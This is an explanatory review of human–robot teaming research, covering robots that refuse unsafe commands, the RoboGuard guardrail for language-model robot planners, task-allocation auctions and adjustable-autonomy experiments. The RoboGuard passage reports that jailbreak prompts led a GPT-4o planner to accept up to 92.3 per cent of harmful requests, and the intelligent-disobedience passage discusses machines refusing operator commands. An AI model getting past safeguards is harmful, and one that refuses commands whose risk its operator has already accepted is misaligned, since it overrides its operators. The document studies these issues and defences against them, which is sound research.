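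Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their method with a small humanoid robot at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and explained why. The person repeated the command, and the robot refused again because walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the command once more, and the robot walked forward.

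The promise worked because the robot's safety rule allowed for exceptions. This soft limit is better than one that yields to extra force, because the person has to give a reason that bears on the danger. But the robot accepted the promise without verifying it. A hurried operator could just as easily tell a drone that the road below was closed. Briggs and Scheutz described the demonstration as a proof of concept and planned systematic tests. Some of the robot's explanations also depended on hand-written cases.

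Work on "rebel" agents deals more generally with software that may refuse or depart from the goals people give it. Intelligent disobedience is a narrower idea that takes its name from guide dog training. A guide dog refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to, because the handler's purpose is to cross safely. A drone might similarly refuse to fly up a gully because it has detected a cable that the operator cannot see. To do this well, the drone needs an accurate model of what the operator is trying to achieve. If the model is wrong, the drone may refuse a command whose risk the operator had already considered and accepted.

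### Guardrails for plans written by language models

Language-model planners need vetoes that depend on context, because a rule such as "do not harm anyone" forbids different actions depending on who is in the building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which translates such rules into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings.

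A designer first supplies the rules and a description of what the robot can do. During the mission, a second language model receives the rules, the description and a map of nearby places, objects and people, but never the user's instructions. It applies the rules one by one and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never go to region 3". Ordinary software then checks the planner's sequence of actions against these constraints.

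RoboGuard's published algorithm either passes the whole proposed plan or replaces it with the safety constraints, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe it as following the plan as closely as safety allows. This makes it closer to a Simplex switch than to a barrier filter that trims a command.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. They gave the planner 70 harmful requests, covering seven kinds of behaviour, on randomised maps of indoor and outdoor sites. Without RoboGuard, the planner rejected almost all the requests when they were put plainly, but accepted up to 92.3 per cent when the prompts were designed to defeat its safeguards. With RoboGuard, the figure fell to 2.3 per cent, and was 5.2 per cent in the hardest test.

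In tests on the office-building maps, removing the second model's step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. The failures that remained with the reasoning in place came from missing or inadequate constraints, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The mathematical guarantee covers only the constraints that the model writes.

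On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe tasks. Ten tasks are too few to rule out unnecessary refusals. A guardrail that wrongly blocked one safe plan in ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of allowing all ten.

*LogicGuard* (2025) also uses temporal logic to criticise a language model's plans. It was tested only in simulated environments, including Minecraft, and the paper warns that relying too heavily on language models in real robots could be hazardous.

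RoboGuard's constraints can only be as good as its map. In one physical test, the robot began with an empty map, so RoboGuard had no constraint about people. It added one when the robot found a person, and then stopped the robot from driving into them. This protection depended on the robot detecting the person in time. Ravichandran and colleagues add that temporal logic may be unsuitable where a robot's physical dynamics affect safety. A plan can include only permitted places and still send a drone between them too fast to stop, so a guardrail that checks plans also needs something like a barrier filter to check the motion.

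## Experiments on people and planners reassigning vehicles together

When a team loses a vehicle, software can divide the remaining tasks in about a second, but the operator may know something that no sensor has recorded. Researchers have paired people with planners in simulators to test whether the two assign vehicles better together, and how much extra work this gives the person.

### How OPS-USERS divides the work

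Much of the evidence comes from OPS-USERS, a system that researchers at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences developed for military search missions. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) describes how one operator supervises two search aircraft, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles look for moving targets, track the ones they find and attack the hostile ones.

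The operator chooses the tasks, and the software decides which vehicle does each one and when. The operator also identifies targets, sets their priority and approves every missile launch. The operator can click on the map to add a search task at that location, but cannot assign it to a particular vehicle.

A planner on the ground proposes a schedule, and the operator must approve its tasks before they go to the vehicles. The vehicles then divide the approved tasks among themselves and can swap them later without further approval. Both the planner and the operator can propose changes, so the system is mixed-initiative in the looser sense.

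To review a proposal, the operator opens a screen that shows the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy. When the operator drags an unassigned task into the working copy, the planner recalculates. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or have more important work, the task moves back out of the working copy.

A person should be most useful in the search, because the vehicles plan only four waypoints ahead. Each vehicle keeps a map of the chance p that each cell contains an undiscovered target. When it observes a fraction f of a cell, p becomes p(1 − f), so seeing half of a cell cuts a 20 per cent chance to 10 per cent. The vehicle then picks the path with the best chance of revealing new targets. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so the software cannot look much further ahead. A vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby cells and never reach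 a more promising area across the map that a person can spot at a glance.

### An auction with two aircraft and three tasks

To divide the tasks, the vehicles use the consensus-based bundle algorithm, an auction without an auctioneer. It alternates between two phases until the assignment stops changing:

1. **Task selection.** Each vehicle builds a list of tasks, called a bundle, one task at a time. Its bid for each task is the amount by which that task would raise the score of its plan.
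2. **Conflict resolution.** Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also drops any tasks it added afterwards, because those bids assumed that it would do the lost task.

Suppose aircraft 2 and aircraft 4 have to search a gully, a stream and a ridge. Reaching a place after t minutes scores 20 − t points, and the search itself takes no time. The table gives invented flying times in minutes.

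| From | To the gully | To the stream | To the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2's position | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Aircraft 4's position | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| The gully | – | 4 | 7 |
| The stream | 4 | – | 8 |

Aircraft 2 starts with the gully, its best single task, and bids 20 − 4 = 16. From there it would reach the stream at minute 8 and the ridge at minute 16, so it bids 12 for the stream and 4 for the ridge. Aircraft 4 also starts with the gully and bids 18. It would then reach the stream at minute 6 and the ridge at minute 14, so it bids 14 for the stream and 6 for the ridge.

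When the two aircraft exchange bids, aircraft 4 wins all three tasks and aircraft 2 has to start again with an empty list. Now that it isn't going to the gully first, aircraft 2 can reach the ridge in six minutes, so it bids 14 and beats aircraft 4's bid of 6. It still cannot win the gully or the stream. Aircraft 4 gives up the ridge and keeps the other two, and the auction ends with a total score of 14 + 18 + 14 = 46. In this example, no other division of the tasks scores higher.

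Each aircraft needed only the other's bids, not its position or remaining fuel. The algorithm always reaches a conflict-free assignment if messages can travel between all the vehicles. In OPS-USERS, it could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second.

### Do people improve the planner's schedules?

Cummings, How and their colleagues trained 31 people for about half an hour and gave each three ten-minute missions. A flashing green button and a sound prompted them to review a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The planner could usually produce a schedule every ten seconds, so the researchers withheld the others.

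Only nine of the 31 people consistently reviewed schedules when prompted, and they changed about 30 per cent of the schedules. These nine performed significantly better than the other 22, and the researchers used only their results in the main comparison. By contrast, a single operator who ran 27 missions opened every schedule when prompted but accepted it unchanged, and never added a search task unprompted.

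| Measure | The nine collaborators, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | At least 20 per cent more at every interval, and up to 50 per cent more |
| Area searched | Up to 30 per cent more at the 30- and 45-second intervals, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference |

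This pattern fits the design of the system. Tracking requires quickly calculating which vehicle should revisit which target, and the planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Neutralising a target followed the simple rule that the armed aircraft shadowed it until permission came.

The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the interval between prompts grew. Cummings and colleagues think this is because vehicles search when they have no other task, and longer intervals delay the approval of new tracking and attack tasks. Some of the planner's apparent weakness at short intervals may therefore have come from the approval schedule rather than its method of searching.

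The 50 per cent figure probably overstates what an ordinary operator would add. If 31 people were equally able, the nine highest scorers would still average about one standard deviation above the mean through luck alone. The researchers sorted people by how they responded to prompts, not by score, so the bias is probably smaller. Its size is unknown without a comparison between all 31 people and the obedient operator.

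The obedient missions also came from one person, who usually clicked within half a second. Twenty-seven missions give a fair idea of how the planner's results vary between missions, but not of how they would vary between obedient people.

A more serious problem is that the obedient operator differed from the nine both in accepting every schedule and in adding no search tasks, so the extra targets could have come from editing schedules, from adding search tasks or from both. Adding a search task is ordinary delegation, which would work even with a planner that never proposed anything. The experiment needed another group that added search tasks but accepted every schedule to show whether joint replanning itself helped.

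### How often should the planner interrupt?

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) compares operators who cooperated with the planner to those who did not. It found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and eventually worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

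Ignoring the prompts may not have caused the poor results. People who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft, while those with video-game experience tended to cooperate more. Someone who is quick with a mouse might both keep up with the prompts and find more targets. Assigning people at random to follow or ignore the prompts would separate the effect of ignoring them from the effect of such differences between people.

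Some people had reasons for resisting the planner. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that the planner frustrated about 35 per cent of participants in the same study. One complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". The operator could choose tasks but could not change how the planner scored a schedule.

The nine collaborators coped well at all three intervals. Their utilisation averaged 44 per cent, well below the 70 per cent at which the performance of an operator directing several vehicles can drop significantly, according to earlier research cited by Cummings and How. But this measure excludes time spent monitoring the display, and the nine were the people who managed best.

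The 70 per cent threshold is a useful warning, but there is no reason to expect a sudden change there. In the simple queue model described earlier, clearing a request takes on average 1.8 times as long as answering it when utilisation is 44 per cent, and this ratio rises smoothly to 3.3 at 70 per cent.

Operators could instead choose the interval between prompts themselves. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that most operators changed the rate of prompts when they could, and that they successfully regulated their task switching to moderate their workload. The initial setting still influenced the rates they chose for the rest of the mission, and starting with more frequent prompts led to significantly worse performance. Designers therefore need to choose the default carefully even if operators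 can change it.

### Joint allocation compared with manual allocation

The OPS-USERS experiment had no group that assigned vehicles by hand. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) included manual assignment as a comparison in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, which tested 40 people working in pairs. One member of each pair planned for six simulated aircraft, and the other watched the camera feeds and labelled targets.

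Each pair flew four missions of up to ten minutes, two with manual allocation and two with a planner. In one mission of each kind, three aircraft dropped out at unexpected times. The planner proposed an allocation on request or after a loss, and the pair could change it before sending it to the aircraft.

The planner used max-sum, an algorithm in which aircraft and tasks are nodes in a network and exchange messages about possible assignments. The message from a task to an aircraft gives, for each assignment open to that aircraft, the highest score achievable if the others choose as well as possible. The aircraft adds up the messages from all its tasks and picks the assignment with the highest total:

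z(x) = sum of the task messages r(x), for each possible assignment x

The totals are exact if the network has no loops, and usually good approximations if it does.

If the operator sends one aircraft to a particular task, the software deletes that aircraft's links to every other task. Max-sum then works out the best plan that respects the human's choice. For example, suppose three aircraft, A, B and C, each have to take one of three places, with these invented scores:

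| Aircraft | Gully | Stream | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The best plan sends A to the gully, B to the stream and C to the ridge, for a total of 24. If the operator sends A to the stream instead, sending B to the gully and C to the ridge gives 20, while the reverse gives 19, so the software moves only B. By the planner's scores, the operator's choice lowers the total by 4 points. The change is still justified if the operator has information that outweighs those 4 points, such as a sighting by the stream.

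With the planner, people assigned individual aircraft to tasks by hand about five times per mission, compared with about 25 times without it. In missions where they lost aircraft, they also made an average of 32 fewer mouse clicks with the planner. But it did not help them find significantly more targets, whether or not they lost aircraft.

After losses, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall (p = 0.052) but was significant only for tasks at a single point on the map. The standard deviation with the planner was 8.1, larger than the average, so a few pairs with very high counts probably account for much of the difference.

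The person doing the planning also rated the workload of each mission on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire:

| Mission | Manual allocation | Joint allocation |
|---|---|---|
| No aircraft lost | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three aircraft lost | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The paper's abstract claims "lower workloads and better performance in re-planning tasks" for the mixed-initiative system. Workload was lower only after aircraft dropped out, by just 1.1 points, and the planner made the work feel harder when nothing went wrong. The statistical test supports a narrower conclusion, that the planner's effect on workload depended on whether aircraft dropped out. The performance claim is based on the saving in clicks and the uncertain difference in completed tasks.

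The interviews suggest why. Some participants did not trust the new allocations and kept checking them, including one who did so "from the corner of my eye". When they moved one aircraft, max-sum sometimes rearranged the others in a way they disliked, so they had to make further changes. They also noticed that max-sum did not avoid ground already searched.

Pairs found fewer targets when aircraft dropped out, but the design makes it harder to measure how much the losses contributed. With each method, every pair flew the mission without losses first, and performance declined over the session, which Ramchurn and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

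Some participants planned for losses without any special feature by sending two aircraft to an important area "just in case the other one dropped out". One participant wanted to tell the planner in advance what to do if a particular aircraft failed. A policy system such as KAoS can store this kind of conditional rule.

### Changing the planner's goals

An operator who keeps correcting schedules for the same reason might do better to change the planner's objective function, the formula that scores each possible schedule. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) modified OPS-USERS so that operators could adjust this formula during a mission.

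Operators could prioritize any of five goals: covering ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected one a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

Suppose schedule A scores 0.6 for ground covered and 0.5 for tracking, while schedule B scores 0.3 and 0.9. The planner adds the two scores, with a weight of 1 for each goal the operator selects and 0.05 for each goal left unselected. If the operator selects only ground coverage, A gets 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.625 and B gets 0.345, so the planner proposes A. If the operator also selects tracking, A gets 1.1 and B gets 1.2, so the planner proposes B. One click can therefore change every later proposal, whereas editing a schedule changes only that schedule.

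Thirty people took part, ten with each of three interfaces. One group had a fixed formula, another could select one goal at a time, and the third could select any combination of goals. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one in which the rules changed every five minutes.

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who could combine goals were better than those with the fixed formula at correcting the labels of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived, which Clare and colleagues treat as evidence of better situation awareness. The people who could combine goals also tended to answer questions about the mission more accurately than the fixed-formula group, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Utilisation was similar in all three groups.

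Operators who selected one goal at a time found the most new targets during the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the rules made finding them the top priority. But three of these ten operators later destroyed a hostile target while the rules still forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If such violations were equally likely with every interface, all three would fall in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that selecting one goal at a time makes violations more likely.

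A plausible explanation is that these operators had to keep switching goals. They changed the formula an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Requiring human approval for every launch did not prevent the violations, because the operator giving approval was the same person who had lost track of the rules.

The effect on trust was mixed. People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules than other participants and did no better in their missions. One still felt the need "to trick [the planner] into doing things". Clare and colleagues observed that trust fell when a schedule looked illogical, regardless of its quality. Giving operators more control may therefore make them more confident in themselves without helping them judge when the planner is right.

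### When a scheduling aid adds to the work

A planner can also try to protect the operator by predicting when the work will pile up. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested this with 12 people, each supervising four simulated aircraft that had to strike targets at set times. They compared four aids:

- a table of times and next actions
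- a colour-coded timeline
- the timeline with warnings of future bottlenecks and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto

Each person used one aid in two half-hour sessions, with seven unexpected events in one session and 13 in the other. The choice of aid made no significant difference in the quieter session. In the busier one, people who received bottleneck warnings performed worst.

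The warnings led operators to request too many changes to the strike times. Requests were almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead and had no chance at the last moment, so operators had an incentive to act early. But the predictions were less reliable further ahead, and operators under pressure treated a possible bottleneck 15 minutes away as seriously as one five minutes away. The software also dealt with each conflict separately, so following its advice could create another conflict later. Operators spent time changing future plans while current tasks needed attention.

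Only three people used each aid, so one or two people who planned poorly could have produced much of the difference. The effect of the busier session is better established, because all 12 people flew both sessions. They destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session, typically after missing a message that had removed the target from the plan.

Operators with automatic firing also destroyed more wrong targets than those with the timeline, with or without warnings, and Cummings and Mitchell suggest that automatic firing made them complacent. However, the differences between aids were not statistically significant, and operators with the plain table also made more of these mistakes than the timeline groups.

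Operators handled overload in different ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left an aircraft circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. Two people are too few to show which strategy is better, but a planner that keeps proposing work for all four aircraft would make it harder for an overloaded operator to set two of them aside.

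## Experiments on who should change the level of autonomy

A change in the level of autonomy alters how much a vehicle may decide for itself, whereas a planner's proposal changes which vehicle does which task. Several research groups have tested whether the operator, the software or both should be able to change the level of autonomy.

Software that can change a robot's autonomy needs a trigger, an event or measurement that prompts the change. Hardin and Goodrich list those that earlier systems typically used: a change in the operator's workload, bodily signs of stress, a robot's own diagnosis that it is stuck, and poor progress on the task. Each is only a rough guide to whether someone else should take over. An overloaded operator may still be steering better than the software would, and a robot that has stopped may be where its operator wants it.

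### One supervisor and 200 searchers

In the simulation by Hardin and Goodrich, one supervisor and 200 robots searched for five missing people. Ten items from each person's backpack lay nearby as clues, among hundreds of irrelevant objects. The robots added whatever they found to a queue, and the supervisor kept or rejected each item.

The robots had three levels of responsibility. At the high level, they chose their own areas, swept them in lines 30 metres apart and moved on. At the medium level, they searched closely around a backpack item until the supervisor confirmed that they had found its owner. At the low level, they swept an assigned area and then waited.

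Each participant tried different arrangements for changing the level:

- With system-set autonomy, the supervisor only sorted items. When the supervisor identified a backpack item, some of the robots began a close search around it.
- With operator-set autonomy, the supervisor made every change, either through a menu or by drawing a search area and assigning robots to it.
- With mixed initiative, the robots started at the high level, but the supervisor could send them anywhere. Either the supervisor or a newly identified backpack item could start a close search. Robots that finished an assigned area chose the next one themselves.

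Even the system-set arrangement therefore depended on the supervisor, because no close search began while a backpack item was still waiting in the queue.

The first experiment, with 12 people, varied the workload by scattering either 200 or 400 distracting objects. The extra objects raised the average wait for classification from 926 to 1,726 simulator steps under operator-set autonomy, and from 511 to 2,059 under mixed initiative. But neither the workload nor the arrangement significantly affected how many missing people the team found. The robots were apparently numerous and capable enough to do well however the supervisor managed them.

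For the second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting an object. In some trials, the supervisor had a map of likely areas, one of which was wrong.

| Measure in the second experiment | System-set | Operator-set | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Tied for most | Tied for most |
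| Average time to classify an item | 163 steps | 923 steps | 550 steps |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time robots sat idle | None | 18% | None |

The robots whose autonomy level was set by the system covered the most ground, but 400 of the 455 objects to find were distractions. Under mixed initiative, the robots travelled just as far but went back over likely areas. Repeating the search made sense because one wide sweep had only a 25 per cent chance of detecting an object in its path. If the sweeps are independent, three of them raise the chance to 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent.

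The evidence that mixed initiative beats operator-set autonomy is weaker than the evidence that it beats system-set autonomy. "Probability of success" is a score calculated from where a missing person might be and how well the robots searched there. The reported test compared all three arrangements together, so the poor system-set result alone could have produced the difference it found. The number of people found, which matters most in a rescue, was tied.

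The clearest advantage of mixed initiative over operator-set autonomy was that it saved supervisors time. They spent significantly less effort managing robots and classified items faster. Under operator-set autonomy, robots sat idle because supervisors were busy, did not notice that a sweep had ended or could not easily find the waiting robots on the display. System-set autonomy left supervisors the most time for classification because it was their only task.

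The supervisor's map made little difference to most measures. Although supervisors had good knowledge of where to look, Hardin and Goodrich observed that they often sent distant robots to an area when uncommitted ones were closer. This inefficiency matters less in a team of 200 than in a team of four.

### When does mixed initiative help?

Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative can work well if it meets at least three conditions:

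1. The supervisor and the robots have complementary abilities.
2. The robots can make progress without waiting for the supervisor.
3. The supervisor can interact efficiently with many robots.

The design of the second experiment helped create the first condition. Hardin and Goodrich weakened the robots' sensors partly to make human judgement more important, and they acknowledge that the new values no longer matched the models of search-and-rescue experts. Only the supervisor could see the map of likely areas, and under system-set autonomy the supervisor could not act on it. The gap might have been smaller if the robots could also have read the map.

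Earlier experiments by Goodrich and colleagues also support the second condition. In one, 11 people each commanded three simulated robots that chased three opponents through a maze. At random moments, a game of Tetris interrupted the chase, during which the person could neither see nor command the robots.

The robots were in contact with an opponent most often in the two versions that let a robot start wandering when it had no command. Another version ranked behind these two. It let robots free themselves when stuck and follow opponents automatically, and gave the operator a command to move the whole team, but its robots stopped after each team move. The versions differed in several behaviours, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of wandering. Contact is also an incomplete measure of success, since tagging an opponent took two robots.

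More independence also makes it easier to overlook a robot that has failed. In another of these experiments, 16 people guided one robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They soon noticed that the robot had stopped when they were steering by hand, but took significantly longer when they had given it a series of waypoints to follow, unless an alarm sounded and an icon flashed. An operator who gives robots more freedom therefore has a greater need for a trigger that returns control to the operator. Goodrich and colleagues warn, however, that unwarranted automatic changes in autonomy could cancel the benefit, just as false alarms make a warning less useful.

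People can also cope with a high workload without changing any robot's autonomy. In a third experiment, 23 people guided three robots towards goals, steering some by hand and giving others only a target region. A model by Goodrich and colleagues assumed that people would attend to the robots in turn. In the most complex maze, people who had to steer two or three robots by hand did better than the model predicted. They had stopped assigning each robot to a goal and instead spread the robots out, guided whichever was near a goal and ignored distant goals.

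Software that monitored only workload might have taken over a robot just as the operator had found a good way to manage the team. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that adjustable autonomy should cover the style of managing a team as well as each robot's level of autonomy. In their remaining experiment, showing operators how well the robots were coordinating improved performance, which suggests that changing the display is another option.

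### Robots that ask for help with assembly

In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) tested physical robots that had to work closely together. One robot braced a loose connector, another pushed a beam into it, and a third watched with cameras. The team built a square frame from four beams.

They compared four arrangements. In the first, the robots worked alone, and in the second, the operator steered everything. In "system-initiative" runs, the robots could ask for help, but the operator could not interrupt them. In "mixed-initiative" runs, the robots could ask for help, and the operator could also take over at any time.

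Most tasks had two parts, acting and monitoring, and the operator could take either one. For example, the robots could push in a beam well enough, but their cameras were barely accurate enough to tell when it was fully in place. The operator could judge that from the video while the robots pushed. When a camera lost sight of a marker, the operator could aim it while software checked whether the marker had come into view.

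The robots' trigger for asking was a comparison of expected times. If p is the chance that the robot's next attempt succeeds, then

expected time if the robot tries = p × (time to succeed) + (1 − p) × (time to fail + expected time from then on)

The software calculated the same quantity for the operator and gave the next attempt to whichever had the lower value. It used records of earlier attempts and updated them for each operator. Because a task that had failed once was more likely to fail again, p depended on how many attempts had already failed.

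Suppose a robot has a 70 per cent chance of inserting a beam, and takes 60 seconds if it succeeds and 90 seconds if it fails. The operator always succeeds, in 120 seconds. If the robot tries once and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (90 + 120) = 105 seconds. This is less than 120 seconds, so the robot should try first. If it fails, its chance of success drops to 40 per cent. The expected time with a second attempt would then be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (90 + 120) = 150 seconds, which is more than 120, so the robot should ask for help.

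The software did not consider whether the operator was already busy. If the operator in this example had 90 seconds of other work to finish first, asking would take 210 seconds. Another attempt would take at most 204 seconds on average, so the robot should try again. Sellner and colleagues acknowledge that their robots could send one operator several requests at once and then have to wait while the operator handled them one at a time.

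They also found that an operator could not effectively hand a task back to the software. It would repeat its calculation, usually reach the same answer and return the task. The records would change the result only after many such exchanges.

Both operators were project members. The researchers had hoped to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than the experts. Each operator made 48 single-beam runs: 12 with full manual control, 16 in the system-initiative mode and 20 in the mixed-initiative mode. The robots made another 24 runs alone.

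Successful runs took 729 to 911 seconds on average under manual control and 437 to 492 seconds under the other arrangements. The robots succeeded in 75 per cent of runs when working alone, compared with 96 per cent under manual control. Success rates for the two shared arrangements generally fell in between, and mixed initiative was the more reliable of the two. A frame has four sides, so if failures are independent, the chance of finishing a whole frame is 0.75⁴ = 32 per cent for the robots alone and 0.96⁴ = 85 per cent under manual control.

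The percentages correspond to 18 successes in 24 runs for the robots alone and 23 in 24 for manual control. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The evidence that the robots alone were faster is much stronger than the evidence that manual control was more reliable.

In system-initiative runs, the operators worked on something else with their screens off until a sound alerted them, while in mixed-initiative runs they watched constantly. The higher success rate of mixed initiative may therefore have come from the extra attention as well as the right to interrupt. For one operator, the system-initiative mode was no more reliable than the robots working alone, because robots can ask for help only with failures they detect.

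Both shared arrangements roughly halved workload compared with manual control, but one operator found the system-initiative mode frustrating. Sellner and colleagues suggest that the software constantly calls a skilled operator back because it has learned that this person is better at many of the tasks.

Other reports from the project differ on the operator's mental effort. Heger, Hiatt and colleagues (2005), in *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly*, found that mental demand rose in direct proportion to the gain in efficiency. Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, found that workload fell while efficiency approached that of full autonomy.

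An operator who answers a request also needs time to work out what has gone wrong. Sellner and colleagues had 32 people play a video game, then look at a recording of a failed insertion and say which of seven errors had occurred. People answered fastest after watching 5 to 10 seconds of video alongside a simple drawing of the parts, and most accurately after 20 seconds. A wrong diagnosis can waste the whole repair attempt, so answering faster does not always make the repair faster.

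### Should help arrive only when the operator needs it?

A trigger can also switch on an aid for the operator without changing what the robots do. In 2009 Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested this in a simulated reconnaissance mission with uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles. The operators identified targets, planned routes, handled messages and watched for changes on the display. The aid was software that recognised targets in the aircraft's images.

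Operators worked without the aid, with it always on, or with it on only when their accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Both forms of aid improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload. Aid given only below the threshold improved change detection and reduced workload more than constant aid did.

This is good evidence that the timing of help can matter as well as the amount. But accuracy at noticing changes was both the trigger for help and a measure of success, so the system was bound to target it. The lower workload is more independent of the trigger.

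De Visser and Parasuraman followed this with a 2011 study in which the target-recognition software made mistakes. This time the adaptive aid depended on task load. Operators reported more trust, more self-confidence and less workload with it than with constant aid or none. In a simulator, the researchers set the task load, so they can give the software its exact value. A rescue team would have to estimate it from signs such as queue length, and the estimate could be wrong.

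Neither experiment let operators switch the aid on for themselves. In 2012, Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared operator and software control of the level of automation, in a simulation of one person supervising several vehicles. In one condition, participants set the level for their image-analysis tasks. In the other, the software set it according to their performance on four types of task. Participants had a higher workload when they set the level themselves, but they also noticed more changes and felt more confident in their decisions.

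A plausible explanation is that choosing the level of autonomy makes operators keep track of how the mission is going. If so, a designer who removes that task to reduce workload could also make operators less alert. Removing it would make sense if operators were close to overload, but not if they had plenty of spare time.

The RoboFlag experiments, which Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues published in 2005, are a useful baseline because the machine never initiated a change in the level of autonomy. People commanded up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could call automated "plays", steer robots through waypoints or combine the two. Performance was better when they could use both, but workload was slightly higher. In another experiment, flexible interfaces were better than restricted ones with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

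Operator-initiated delegation can therefore work well with a small team if the operator can choose how much detail to specify. The result with eight robots suggests that this flexibility loses its value when the operator has no time to use it, and help from software should be most useful then. But RoboFlag did not include mixed initiative. Hardin and Goodrich compared mixed initiative with letting only the supervisor start changes, but they tested only a team of 200, so the two sets of results cannot establish the team size at which mixed initiative becomes better.

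### When the operator and the software want the same robot

In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) studied one operator driving one robot, so their results apply to teams only indirectly. The results are still valuable because they recorded how often the operator and the software changed the robot's mode, and ran one experiment in simulation and another in a real building.

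The robot had two modes, steering by hand and driving itself to a goal. The trigger for a switch was slow progress. An idealised planner calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, and the software compared this with its actual speed. It smoothed the difference so that a brief hesitation would not cause a switch:

new average error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average error

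The latest error could not exceed 0.1 metres a second. In the simplest version, the software switched modes when the average error passed 0.07. If the average starts at zero, a single maximum error raises it by only 0.006, but if the robot stops completely, the average passes the threshold after 20 updates.

Chiou and colleagues chose these values by replaying an earlier experiment and finding which settings best matched when people had changed modes. The final version graded the error as small, medium or large. It also made an exception for a reversing robot, since its driver was probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

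| Experiment | Arrangement | Driving time | Workload rating | Mode changes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 16 people | Operator-set | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| | System-set | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| | Mixed initiative | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Steering by hand only | 366 s | 38.9 | – |
| | Operator-set | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| | Mixed initiative | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

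In the simulation, people drove a robot through a maze while sensor noise sometimes disrupted the robot and a puzzle sometimes distracted the driver. Mixed initiative was significantly faster than either alternative, and participants found it easier than setting the level of autonomy themselves. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

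Practice may explain part of this result, because the operator-set figures came from the same people's first visit, seven months before they tried the other two arrangements. The comparison between mixed initiative and system-set autonomy is fairer because the researchers varied the order of those two. In mixed-initiative trials, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes, so its main contribution may have been to let people concentrate on the puzzle.

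In the second experiment, a real robot searched offices and a corridor for toy animals, which represented victims, and hazard signs. All 12 people tried each arrangement, in varying order. Operator-set autonomy was significantly faster than steering by hand. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either, and people changed modes more often with it than with operator-set autonomy.

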